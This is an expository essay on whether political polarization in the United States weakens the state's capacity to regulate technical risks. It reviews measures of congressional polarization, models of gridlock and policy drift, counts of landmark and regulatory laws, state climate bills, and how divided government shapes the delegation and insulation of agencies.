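# Does political polarization erode a state's capacity to regulate technical risks?

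## What polarization and regulatory capacity mean

Political polarization is the growing distance between political camps. In the United States, the two main parties have been moving apart for about half a century. Over the same decades, the federal government took on risks that few voters or legislators understand in any detail, including industrial chemicals, complicated financial products, new pathogens and, lately, artificial intelligence. Regulating such a risk takes a legislature that can pass and update laws, agencies that can apply them, and firms and citizens who comply. Polarization may damage all of this, but the damage is hard to show.

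The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the general rules that US agencies have in force, grew from 54,834 pages in 1970 to 188,321 in 2021 (Federal Register 2022). Any measure of the distance between the parties also rose over this period, but two things that both rise for fifty years will correlate even if they are unrelated. Their growth also differed in timing. The code grew by 86 percent in the 1970s, when the parties in Congress had barely begun to separate, and by less than 2 percent between 2016 and 2021, when they were further apart than at any time in the previous half-century. Polarization may have blocked new rules in those later years, a president who had promised to cut regulation may have held the code down, or a code that size may have needed fewer additions. The page totals are consistent with all three explanations.

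In the abstract of their book *Polarized America* (2006), on the archived Voteview site, the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal date the parties' divergence to the mid-1970s, almost exactly when income inequality began to grow and a more liberal immigration policy began to take full effect. They regard these trends as mutually causal, which makes it hard to say what drove what. They find it easier to rule out causes such as redistricting, which cannot be the main one because the Senate also polarized and state boundaries are not redrawn. We can learn far more about regulation from comparisons like this, between a place where the suspected cause is present and one where it is absent, than from a shared upward trend.

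### Polarization, sorting and dislike

Polarization can mean three different things. Party polarization means that parties in a legislature vote less like each other, while members of the same party vote more alike. Sorting means that people with similar views gather in the same party, without anyone's views becoming more extreme. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people who support the other party, regardless of how much the two sides disagree on policy.

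Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, separates the first two with an imaginary electorate of 300 people.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| Polarization without sorting | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| Sorting without polarization | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |

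If every liberal scores −1, every moderate 0 and every conservative +1, the two parties' averages start 0.8 apart. When the moderates join the two camps, the gap stays at 0.8 because each party still has its dissenting wing. When the parties only sort, the gap rises to 2, though nobody has changed an opinion. So a widening gap between party averages can come entirely from sorting, and a legislature can lose the members who used to cross party lines while the mix of views in the chamber stays the same.

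Fiorina finds both sorting and polarization in Congress, where Republicans replaced conservative Southern Democrats, Democrats replaced liberal Northeastern Republicans, and moderates disappeared. He finds mostly sorting among ordinary voters.

Affective polarization has to be measured differently. The American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asks people to rate the parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither warm nor cold. In interviews, the average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), while ratings of people's own party have held fairly steady since the mid-1970s. Part of the drop may come from a change in the question's wording. Until 1982 the survey asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans".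 It then began asking about the parties themselves, which people seem to associate with leaders and activists and rate lower.

Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, argues that a low feeling thermometer rating may reflect plain disagreement about policy, or cheerleading that has no consequences for the respondent. His strongest evidence is a survey by the political scientist Eitan Hersh, which found that about one baseball fan in five would object to a child marrying a fan of the rival team. That is not far below the share of parents who would object to an in-law from the other party. Feelings toward the other party have cooled, but the ratings don't justify calling those feelings hatred.

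### How votes become scores

Most claims about polarization in Congress rest on DW-NOMINATE, a left-right score for each member that Poole and Rosenthal devised in the 1980s. According to Voteview's *About the project*, the closer two legislators are on this measure, the more similar their voting records. Poole's *Spatial Models of Parliamentary Voting* represents each legislator as a point and each recorded vote as a pair of points, one for the policy that follows from a Yea and one for the policy that follows from a Nay. Members tend to vote for the nearer point.

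Suppose a member sits at −0.4, the Yea outcome of some bill lies at −0.2 and the Nay outcome at +0.4. The member is 0.2 from one and 0.8 from the other, and will probably vote Yea. A colleague at +0.5 will probably vote Nay. Only probably, because the model allows for error. With a single left-right dimension the chance of a Yea is

$$P(\text{Yea}) = \Phi\left(\beta\left[e^{-w^2 d_Y^2/2} - e^{-w^2 d_N^2/2}\right]\right)$$

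where d_Y and d_N are the member's distances from the two outcomes, β and w are scaling constants, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A member at equal distance from both outcomes has a chance of exactly one half.

Using only the recorded votes, not the content of the bills, an algorithm searches for the positions of members and outcomes that make the actual record of Yeas and Nays most probable. Members' scores run from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Scores from different decades are comparable because careers overlap. If McGovern was to the left of Leahy and Leahy was to the left of Baucus, then McGovern was to the left of Baucus. Good Authority's *Polarization is real and asymmetric* explains that this comparison works only because members hardly change position during their careers, and only within a stable two-party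 period.

From these scores, Lewis (2026), in *Polarization in Congress*, computes the difference between the two party averages, the share of members who score between −0.25 and +0.25, and the overlap, meaning the share of members who are either Democrats to the right of the most liberal Republican or Republicans to the left of the most conservative Democrat.

All three show polarization rising since 1970. Between 1971–72 and 2021–22 the average House Democrat moved from about −0.31 to −0.38 and the average House Republican from 0.25 to nearly 0.51, according to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, later updated). The number of moderates in Congress fell from more than 160 to about two dozen. In 1971–72, 144 House Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, but since 2002 there have been none. By October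 2025 the gap between the party averages in the Senate had passed 0.9 points, the widest since the Second World War, according to Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025).

Sorting shows up in the same data. In the early 1970s, Southern House Democrats averaged −0.144 and other House Democrats averaged −0.388, but fifty years later the two groups were practically identical. An essay from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) points out that Republicans moved sharply to the right in both North and South over the same period.

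These comparisons begin around 1970, when the gap between the parties was near its low point. In Lewis's data, the House gap was 0.79 in 1879, and it then narrowed over much of the twentieth century. Starting in the early 1970s therefore makes it easier to see cooperation as the normal state of Congress.

The political scientist Frances Lee has raised a more basic objection. Parties compete for office as well as disagreeing about policy, so a minority party may vote against a bill it finds acceptable, to deny the majority a success or to distinguish itself before an election. Vote-based methods record the split but not the motive, so they "cannot distinguish between partisan and ideological conflict," as LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* quotes Lee.

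The problem is easy to see in a cruder measure, the share of congressional votes that divide the parties. In 2025, a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in a record 85.3 percent of recorded votes in Congress, up from the previous record of 74.6 percent in 2023, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026). But 338 of the 577 such votes that Senate Republicans won were on nominations, and the tally counts both the vote to end debate on a nominee and the vote to confirm. A party-line vote on an ambassador is almost no evidence of how far apart the parties are on bank capital.

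Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis have found that standard scores can also understate polarization. Members of the majority party sometimes vote against a bill because it does not go far enough, and the scores then place them near the centre. UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* reports that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies on the Democratic left ranked between the 56th and 187th most liberal members of the House, but were six of the seven most liberal once the researchers allowed for such protest votes. With that correction, polarization in the House is larger and its rise began earlier. This does not resolve Lee's concern, though, because the correction covers protest within the majority and leaves the minority's tactical opposition in the scores.

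The dispute matters for predicting whether a bill can pass. If the parties want different things from a chemicals law, there may be no text that both would accept. But if they are mostly trying to deny each other victories, an obscure technical bill that would bring nobody much credit could still pass. A DW-NOMINATE gap of 0.9 could occur in either case.

Both measures are hard to use outside the United States. Party leaders elsewhere often dictate how members vote, so roll calls mostly reflect party discipline. Feeling thermometer ratings are hard to interpret in a country with six parties, because it is unclear which one counts as the other side.

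### What a capable regulator does

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to detect a risk, make rules about it, enforce them and revise them in time. If a solvent turns out to damage the liver, someone has to notice the pattern, an agency has to set a limit, inspectors have to visit the factories, and the agency has to change the limit when better studies arrive. A state can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. The Economics Observatory likewise argues that there is no single, unified state capacity, and notes that many countries' performance in the Covid-19 pandemic did not match their earlier preparedness scores.

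Researchers therefore measure parts of regulatory capacity. Some count the laws passed, which is simple but leaves out most regulatory activity. In 2014, US agencies issued more than 3,500 binding rules, while Congress and the president enacted 224 laws, according to figures from the political scientist Rachel Potter cited in Bednar (2025), *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*.

The number of final rules can mislead as a measure of regulatory capacity. George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) reports about 4,500 final rules a year in the late 1990s and about 2,300 in 2025, yet the Federal Register has grown longer over the decades, which may mean that each rule now covers more. The count also includes repeals, because an agency must usually issue a new rule to repeal an old one.

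Staff and expertise are more direct measures of capacity. Bednar defines capacity as the expertise, experience and teamwork that let an agency choose between policies and complete the required procedures. Using more than 115 million federal personnel records to measure it, he finds that low-capacity agencies finish fewer of the rules they start.

Outcomes such as deaths or bank failures are what people ultimately care about, but they are the hardest to interpret. Peru and Mongolia have similar incomes per head, but from 2020 to 2022 Peru had 45 percent more deaths than earlier trends implied, while Mongolia had 1.4 percent more, according to the Economics Observatory. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness accounts for 29 percent of the variation between countries in this excess mortality, about twice as much as income does. Most of the variation is left unexplained by the index,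 which is based only on perceptions. Luck also plays a large part in rare disasters, and a bank supervisor can neglect the job for ten years before a bank fails.

### From statute to rule

A US regulation begins with a statute. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Congress rarely writes the technical standard itself. It delegates that job to an agency, which must stay within limits set by the statute. The agency normally publishes a draft in the Federal Register, takes public comments, responds to the important ones and publishes a final rule. That rule usually amends the Code of Federal Regulations, according to *Code of Federal Regulations (CFRs) in Print*, a catalogue page from GPO, the government's printer. White House officials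 review the more significant drafts.

Once an agency issues a rule, opponents can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if it goes beyond the statute or lacks a reasoned basis. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Agencies therefore have less room to reinterpret old statutes, so it matters more whether Congress can update them.

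Under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress, each party can block any new statute. In 1971, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, this was manageable because dozens of members in each party were ideologically closer to the other party than to their own leaders. Now that the parties no longer overlap, a new law needs the consent of the opposing party more or less as a bloc.

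Polarization can block regulatory laws in the United States even under unified government. Republicans passed their large 2025 tax law without any Democratic votes, but they used reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Senate rules largely confine reconciliation to taxing and spending, so a chemical safety law would not qualify. In a parliamentary system, the government usually has a legislative majority, so the same distance between parties need not block legislation.

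### Where polarization could do its damage

In a polarized legislature, bills on new risks fail because they can't get votes from the other party, and old statutes stay the same while the industry changes. This is called policy drift, in which a law loses its effect because it isn't updated as conditions change. In *How party polarization affects governance* (2015), a review of the research, Lee concluded that drift best described what polarization had done to American policy, and found little evidence that polarization had produced ideologically extreme results. Polarization could also have the opposite effect, since a disciplined majority with full control may pass measures that a loose coalition would have given up in negotiations.

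Polarization affects agencies through their leaders, whom the president appoints. The further apart the parties are, the more an agency's goals can change when the other party wins the White House. Career staff may then work for people whose aims they reject (misalignment), and a new administration may undo the last one's rules and enforcement priorities (policy reversal). A company that expects a rule to be repealed in four years has a reason to put off the cost of complying. Bednar adds that as presidents tighten their control, an agency may struggle to hire experienced people, so a president who wants quick results can end up achieving less.

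Public compliance depends on whether people trust the government to act in their interest, and it is harder to trust a party one dislikes. *Polarization and health-related behaviours and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Masha Krupenkin in which Americans who had voted against the sitting president were less likely to follow federal vaccination advice. If that pattern is general, the reluctant group changes with each change of president, and no administration can count on the whole country to comply. The size of the effect depends on the risk. Vaccination requires millions of separate decisions, whereas a capital rule for banks requires the cooperation of a few thousand firms with lawyers and examiners, so voters' dislike of the other party has much less influence on compliance.

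## Whether polarized legislatures pass fewer regulatory laws

A legislature that decides everything by simple majority could polarize and still pass as many laws as before. If members vote for whichever option is nearer to their own position on a left-right scale, the option closest to the median member wins, however far away the other members are. Barber and McCarty, in *Causes and Consequences of Polarization*, start from this benchmark and explain why Congress departs from it. The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes the outcome depend on senators some way from the middle, who move apart as the parties do. Keith Krehbiel worked out the consequences in his pivotal-politics model (1998).

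### The gridlock interval

The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no large enough coalition can agree to change. In a Senate where bills need 60 votes, its boundaries can be found by ranking the 100 senators from most liberal to most conservative. The easiest votes to win for moving a law to the left are those of the 60 most liberal senators, so the bill passes only if the 60th prefers it to the existing law. Moving the law to the right takes senators 41 to 100, so the 41st has to agree. The gridlock interval therefore lies between the 41st and 60th senators, because the 60th will reject any move to the left from there and the 41st will reject any move to the right.

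This example compares two imaginary Senates and ignores the president's veto for simplicity. Each Senate has two parties of 50, with each party's senators spaced evenly along the scale. In the overlapping Senate, one party runs from −0.6 to 0.2 and the other from −0.2 to 0.6. The 41st senator is at about −0.08 and the 60th at about 0.08. In the separated Senate, the parties run from −0.6 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.6. The 41st senator is at about −0.27 and the 60th at about 0.27, so the gridlock interval between them is three and a half times as wide. The most extreme senators hold the same positions in both Senates, but the separated Senate has no one between −0.2 and 0.2. The party averages are 0.4 apart in the overlapping Senate and 0.8 apart in the separated one, and even the larger gap is smaller than the real Senate's.

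The veto would widen the interval further. If a president on the left opposes a bill that moves policy to the right, its supporters need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, so they must win over roughly the 33rd senator from the left instead of the 41st.

The voting threshold matters too, though perhaps less than the distance between the parties. Before 1975 the Senate needed a two-thirds vote to end debate. That rule would widen the overlapping Senate's interval to about −0.14 to 0.14, still only half as wide as the separated Senate's interval under the easier 60-vote rule. According to Barber and McCarty, party polarization and the 1975 reform together account for more than 75 percent of the postwar variation in the width of the real interval.

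### Policy drift

Now suppose that a new industrial process falls outside an existing law's definitions. The law's text hasn't changed, but the law has become looser in practice, and its effect has moved from 0 to 0.2 on the scale.

In the overlapping Senate, a bill to restore the old effect passes with 62 votes, because 62 senators sit to the left of 0.1 and are therefore closer to 0 than to 0.2. In the separated Senate, the same bill gets 50 votes and fails. A weaker version fails too, because every member of the right-hand party sits at 0.2 or beyond and prefers the loosened law to anything to its left. The loosened law stays in place without that party having to propose a bill.

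This is policy drift, a term that the political scientist Jacob Hacker popularized in his work on the American welfare state. The federal minimum wage is probably the plainest case. The law fixes it at $7.25 an hour, and every proposal to raise it after 2007 failed while prices rose. Steven Callander and Krehbiel later added drift to the pivotal-politics model and showed why legislators who expect it might delegate to an agency, which can adjust a rule when Congress can't.

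The Senate has more room to repair a law after a large shift than after a small one. The 60th senator in the separated Senate, at 0.27, will accept any bill closer to 0.27 than the existing law is. If the law has drifted to 0.3, that leaves almost no room for repair. If it has jumped to 0.5, the same senator will accept anything down to about 0.05.

| Effect of the law after the shift | Closest to 0 the overlapping Senate can bring it | Closest to 0 the separated Senate can bring it |
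|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 (no change) |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 (no change) |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

The separated Senate can therefore repair the law almost completely after a disaster large enough to alarm the 60th senator. But if the law becomes a little less effective each year, it ends up near the edge of the gridlock interval and stays there.

The model leaves out vote trading, in which a senator might accept a stricter chemicals law in return for a highway. Barber and McCarty argue that such trades have become harder because most issues now line up on the same left-right scale. In the mid-twentieth century, adding a second scale (mostly for race and civil rights) often explained another 3 to 6 percent of House members' votes. In the Congress of 2011–12, it explained only 1,800 more votes out of almost 600,000. The model also assumes that members vote on the merits. If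 Frances Lee is right that parties oppose each other's bills to deny them a victory, some bills will fail even though the pivotal senator likes them, and the gridlock zone is wider than calculated.

### Counting significant laws

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew listed the significant laws passed by each postwar Congress and found that divided government made no difference to their number. Later researchers have only partly agreed. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, reviews this literature and cites one team that found fewer "landmark" laws under divided government but no fall in important laws generally. He concludes that we can't confidently say Congress is less productive under divided government.

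Mayhew's result is weaker evidence against the pivotal-politics model than it seems, because he tested the effect of which party controlled each branch, not how far apart the parties were. He attributed the result to the bipartisanship of the postwar decades.

McCarty found that Congress passed almost 16 significant laws per two-year term in the ten least polarized terms and slightly more than 10 in the ten most polarized. The gap would have been larger without the burst of legislation after the September 11 attacks, which came in the most polarized term. After controlling for other influences on lawmaking, he estimated that Congress produced between 60 and 166 percent more legislation in the least polarized term than in the most polarized.

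That range is wide, and the shared upward trend is again a problem for the comparison, because the most polarized postwar Congresses are also the most recent. McCarty got similar results from data that go back to the nineteenth century, which is better evidence because those data cover a long fall in polarization as well as a rise.

A count of laws doesn't account for how many problems needed one, so the political scientist Sarah Binder measured the share of issues on the national agenda that Congress resolved by legislation. She identified those issues from unsigned editorials in *The New York Times* and found that more polarized Congresses resolved a smaller share. She also found less legislation when the typical House member and the typical senator were further apart in their views, so some gridlock comes from disagreement between the two chambers.

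Critics object that the newspaper's choice of topics may depend on how Congress is behaving. If Congress resolves 15 of 30 issues, its success rate is 50 percent. If a partisan fight then leads the editors to write about ten more issues that have no chance of passing, the rate drops to 37.5 percent, even though Congress has resolved just as many. McCarty's count doesn't have this flaw, but Binder's share tries to account for demand for legislation. Because the two measures give similar results, they are better evidence together than either is alone.

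### More commands in fewer laws

Farhang objects to both measures because they count a two-page law the same as a thousand-page law. From the 366 laws on Mayhew's list for 1947 to 2008, he kept the 217 that regulate people or firms, in areas that include banking, securities, the environment, consumer protection and labor. Coders then counted the regulatory commands in each law, meaning every separate requirement or prohibition it imposes.

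The number of significant regulatory laws per Congress fell after about 1970, as McCarty and Binder would expect. But the estimated number of commands per Congress grew 62 percent, from 159 in 1969 to 258 in 2008. The number of pages and the number of words stating what people must do grew even faster.

A 1949 amendment to the Fair Labor Standards Act shows what the coders were counting. It took six lines to require employers to pay overtime at one and a half times the "regular rate". Congress then used another 144 lines to define the regular rate and list exemptions, which settled questions it could have left to an agency or a court. Longer laws could just be padded, but Farhang considers this kind of detail real legislative work that a count of laws misses.

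He makes a good case that Congress didn't stop regulating, but his numbers don't measure whether it kept up with the need for rules. Each command counts once, whether it bans a pesticide or requires an annual form. Some of the growth may also reflect an economy with more to regulate. If that need tripled while commands grew by 62 percent, Congress fell behind. Nobody has a good measure of the need, though Binder's editorials come closest.

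Farhang's data also end in 2008, before the 2010 financial reform and the most polarized Congresses on record. Studies of later years use other measures.

### Votes from the other party

The laws that do pass are much more bipartisan than the parties' reputations suggest. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examines the votes on bills that became law from 1973 to 2016. In every Congress, an average of more than 71 percent of the House minority party voted for those bills on initial passage. For Mayhew's landmark laws, the average was 66 percent. Neither average fell noticeably as the parties moved apart, and three of the four Congresses with the highest House minority support sat between 2001 and 2006.

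But this evidence has a selection problem. Curry and Lee looked at bills that became law, and bills that the other party strongly opposes usually don't. In the separated Senate above, every law needs at least ten votes from the other party, so a sample of laws would show plenty of bipartisanship however many bills had died. The pivotal-politics model predicts high minority support for the laws that pass, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how many laws polarization prevented.

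Their second dataset does include the failures. It covers 254 priorities of House and Senate majority parties from 1985 to 2016, identified from the leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers that leaders reserve for their own agenda. The majority got nothing on 49 percent of them and most of what it wanted on 20 percent. It won outright against the opposition of the other party's members and leaders on only ten items (4 percent), including the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. Failure became more common over time, and the Congresses of the 2010s had the worst record. Part of the increase came from fights between mainstream Republicans and the party's Tea Party wing, but a milder upward trend remains when those Congresses are excluded. The increase supports the pessimists, even though Curry and Lee are often cited on the other side.

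Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, extended the list to 2020 and examined where in the legislative process each failed priority had stalled. Majorities failed on 43 percent of their priorities under unified government and 51 percent under divided government, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under unified government, the 60-vote threshold accounted for only a third of the failures. Curry and Lee attribute the rest to disagreement within the majority party and conclude that abolishing the filibuster (the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate) would change less than the filibuster's critics hope.

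Their classification is debatable in at least one case that matters here. They attribute the failure of the 2009–10 climate bill to Democratic disunity, because senators from coal and oil states opposed it. But they also report that its supporters needed three to five Republican votes when Democrats held 59 or 60 seats. That implies at least 55 Democrats would have voted for the bill. Since 55 votes is a majority of the Senate, the party's split defeated the bill only because of the 60-vote rule.

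Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills without the usual 60 votes, but majorities rarely manage more than one such law in a two-year Congress.

There is less information on the years since 2020. Congress passed 34 laws in 2023, according to Jacob, Barton Lee and Gratton, who describe that Congress as on track to be one of the most gridlocked in American history. This count includes trivial laws, so it can't be added to McCarty's series, but it doesn't suggest that lawmaking has recovered.

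### Climate bills in the states

Researchers can compare Congress only with itself in other decades, but they can compare the fifty state legislatures with one another in the same years. For *The Effect of Party Polarization on Environmental Policy* (2022), Martín Vilató collected about 1,270 climate-related bills that state legislators introduced between 2009 and 2018. He measured polarization by the distance between the median Democrat and the median Republican in each chamber.

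Polarization alone had no detectable relationship with whether a bill became law. California's legislature was the most polarized in the country, but Democrats held it by such a wide margin that they didn't need Republican votes. Bills were less likely to pass where the parties' seats differed by less than 5 percent of the total. Martín Vilató puts the drop at about 15 percent in a state with average polarization. He also reports that the drop grows with polarization, but this finding is less certain because the extra effect is statistically significant in only two of the four versions of his analysis that include it.

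A selection problem works in the opposite direction. In chambers with narrow majorities, polarization also made the Democrats' bills milder, which suggests that sponsors tone bills down, or don't introduce them, when they expect to lose. The share of introduced bills that pass would then understate the effect of polarization on lawmaking.

The parties sometimes agree even on climate, one of the most partisan technical subjects in America. Renae Marshall and Matthew Burgess found that a third of the state climate bills they examined had passed with co-sponsors from both parties, according to UC Santa Barbara.

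The state results help show how far the American findings apply to other countries. In most state legislatures, which have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule, polarization slows lawmaking mainly when neither party has a secure majority. A parliamentary government with a disciplined majority is closer to California than to the US Senate, so polarization in such a system should mainly make laws swing when the government changes. The gridlock interval finding shouldn't be applied to legislatures where a minority can't block a bill.

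### One large reform or many small updates

McCarty's and Farhang's counts can both be right, because Congress passes fewer significant laws but puts more into each one. Whether this reduces its capacity to regulate a risk depends on how quickly the risk changes.

Suppose significant legislation has to cover 40 subjects in turn. At 16 laws per two-year term, Congress returns to each subject every five years, and at 10 laws, every eight. One thorough law every eight years may be better than two hasty ones if the science is settled and the industry changes slowly. But if a technology is replaced every two years, the statute is out of date most of the time, however many commands it contains. Congress took 40 years to overhaul its 1976 chemicals law, so eight years may be optimistic.

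Detailed laws can be harder to apply to new risks. A law that tells an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" can cover a new technology, while a law that lists the regulated substances by name doesn't cover a new one until Congress adds it. If polarized Congresses write longer and more specific laws, as Farhang's word counts indicate, those laws may become outdated sooner. Agencies can solve part of this problem. Farhang found that 88 percent of the commands gave an agency the power to make rules, impose sanctions or decide cases. But an agency can make only the updates its statute allows, and *Loper Bright* has narrowed agencies' room to make them.

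The main reason for optimism is that parties don't take a position on everything, and laws that few voters notice get more minority-party support on average than landmark laws. Curry and Lee cite the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 as a typical modern law. It changed how the government reviews drugs and medical devices, and it passed with support from both parties. A law on a technical risk that has not yet become a campaign issue has a decent chance of similar support.

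However, legislators may not spend floor time on an obscure subject that nobody is fighting over. Obscure risks also often become prominent after an accident, when legislators become more willing to act and party leaders become more interested in who gets the blame. Barber and McCarty note Frances Lee's finding that partisan splits have grown on issues with no ideological content, in step with the splits on ideological ones. So being technical does not protect a subject from party conflict.

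### Is gridlock a safeguard?

Some people think a legislature that struggles to pass laws is doing its job. Supporters of the filibuster, as summarized by the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, say that it protects minorities and that the bills that survive it have the support of a supermajority of senators and, in theory, of most Americans. *The Legislative Filibuster* (Hatch Center, 2022) argues in a foreword that having to negotiate makes a majority moderate its goals.

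For regulation, the best version of this argument is about stability. A chemical plant takes years to build and decades to pay off, and its owners may care more about whether a rule will last than about what it requires. Reversals happen where majorities can act alone. Martín Vilató found that when Republicans took over a state chamber, the climate bills introduced there became less green, especially if the previous bills had been very green and the parties were far apart. He found some movement the other way after Democratic takeovers. Gridlock also protects existing safeguards. A widening interval makes an old environmental statute as hard to repeal as to strengthen, and Congress passed most of the major ones in the 1960s and 1970s.

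The main objection to this defence of gridlock is policy drift. Gridlock keeps a law's text stable, but firms and the public live with the law's effect, which moved from 0 to 0.2 in the example above. The defence works for risks that stay roughly the same, such as lead in drinking water, but it is much weaker for risks from new products, where doing nothing amounts to loosening the rule.

Gridlock may also feed the polarization that causes it. Jacob and colleagues ran an online experiment with almost 9,000 voting-age Americans. They told a random half about the high level of gridlock in Congress, then asked everyone to choose between candidates in hypothetical elections. Moderates who had read about gridlock were more willing to vote for an extreme candidate from their own party, probably because an extreme promise is less frightening when it is unlikely to become law. Moderates still preferred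 moderate candidates, and survey choices may not match real votes, so the size of the real effect is uncertain. If the effect holds up, the filibuster makes bills more moderate but also helps elect less moderate legislators.

Policy can change even when a polarized legislature passes no new laws. President Obama never approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline, President Trump issued an order in its favor soon after taking office, and President Biden cancelled its permit on his first day. None of these decisions required a new law, so gridlock in Congress did not give the company behind the pipeline the stable rules it wanted.

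## How divided governments design the regulators they create

Presidents could reverse one another on Keystone XL because the permit was theirs to grant. How a law is applied can also change with the presidency, because the president appoints the people who run the agency. Members of Congress who distrust the president can write a more detailed statute that leaves the agency fewer choices. They can also divide the job among several bodies, shield the agency's leaders from the White House, or let private parties sue violators.

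Gridlock gives legislators a stronger reason to limit an agency when they create it. In the separated Senate described earlier, an agency could move its rules anywhere between −0.27 and 0.27 without a bill passing to reverse the change. In the overlapping Senate, that range is only −0.08 to 0.08. Boushey and McGrath (2016) accordingly expect conflict between the branches to create openings for civil servants to pursue their own policy goals. Legislators can foresee this too, and the harder an agency will be to correct later, the more they gain by limiting it at the start.

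### Detail and discretion

A legislature can constrain a regulator most directly by giving it a specific instruction. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives the example of benzene, a toxic solvent. If Congress had written an exposure limit of one part per million into the workplace safety law of 1970, the labor secretary would have had little choice but to apply it, because courts would have overturned anything else.

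Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much choice Congress left to the executive in 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992. They started with the share of a law's main provisions that delegate authority (r). They then reduced it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained (k), such as expiry dates, spending caps and compulsory public hearings:

$$d = r\left(1 - \frac{k}{14}\right)$$

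If 20 of a law's 40 main provisions delegate authority, its delegation ratio is 0.5. If the law also contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, its discretion score falls to 0.25. The average law scored 0.18. With other influences controlled for, divided government lowered the score by about 0.04, more than a fifth of the average.

Congress, however, left the executive more discretion on complex subjects, which Epstein and O'Halloran identified by how many hearings the relevant committees held. In their example of airline safety, legislators get little credit when planes land safely and face intense scrutiny when one crashes, so they would rather leave the details to experts. Legislators have more reason to write tax law themselves, because targeted tax breaks win them supporters. Several of the largest postwar tax laws left the executive no discretion, while the 1966 amendments to the Clean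 Air Act scored 0.57 on the discretion index. A Congress that distrusts the president will therefore probably still delegate the regulation of technical risks, but with more conditions.

*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* found that more than 99 percent of major laws from 1947 to 2016 delegate. Epstein and O'Halloran found 25 laws that delegated nothing, perhaps because they worked from published summaries instead of the full texts. How much divided government explains delegation is also in some doubt. In a conference paper that used Epstein and O'Halloran's data, Lavertu found that public attention to an issue was a far more robust predictor.

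State laws offer a cleaner comparison, because many legislatures write laws on the same subject at the same time. In *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of their book on bureaucratic discretion, Huber and Shipan (2002) examined every state law affecting recipients of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) over two years. They measured a law's detail by its length in words, and found longer laws under divided government. Legislatures also need time and staff to write such laws. Agencies tend to keep more discretion when the two chambers disagree, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*.

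Padding and extra programs can inflate a law's word count, but this matters less when comparing laws on a single subject than when comparing all the laws Congress passes.

Detailed laws are poorly suited to risks that change quickly. A benzene limit in the statute would protect workers from a lenient labor secretary, but it would also stop a careful one from tightening the limit after new studies unless 60 senators agreed. The political scientist Terry Moe, quoted by Epstein and O'Halloran, argues that legislators knowingly burden agencies with "cumbersome, complicated, technically inappropriate structures" to protect a law from future officials. An expiry date forces Congress to revisit the subject, and half of the laws in the sample had some kind of time limit. But if Congress is gridlocked when the date arrives, the agency may lose its authority altogether.

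### Keeping the president at a distance

Congress can also insulate an agency, or make it harder for a president to control. Fixed terms and a rule against firing leaders without good cause limit the president's power to remove them. A board with members from both parties limits whom the president can appoint, and a separate source of revenue protects the agency from the annual budget fight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is insulated.

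In a 2003 book, the political scientist David Lewis studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that divided government made insulated agencies more likely only when the opposition had a large majority, because a Congress without one can't impose a design that the president dislikes. Legal scholars often cite him for the broader claim that divided government produces insulated agencies.

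The legal scholars Patrick Corrigan and Richard Revesz disputed even this. They collected data on 68 agencies and summarized the results in The Regulatory Review's *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* (2017). The larger the opposition's majority in the Senate, the more likely insulation was, but the House had no similar effect, and party control explained little of the variation between agencies.

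David Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, replied that their list left out agencies that Congress or a president had since abolished, as well as most agencies inside larger departments. Most of these agencies are uninsulated, so omitting them would hide part of the effect. He also noted that, by their own estimates, increasing the opposition's share of Senate seats from 50 to 60 percent would raise the chance of an insulating feature, usually about 33 percent, by 25 to 36 percentage points. When he reran his models, divided government increased insulation once the opposition held about 57 to 63 percent of House seats, but for four of his five measures he couldn't rule out that the true effect was zero.

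Both sides therefore find that a large opposition majority matters, and such majorities have become rare. From 1995 to 2024, the largest in the House was the 247 of 435 seats (just under 57 percent) that Republicans won in 2014. If Lewis is right, recent divided Congresses have mostly been too weak to insulate the agencies they might have wanted to protect.

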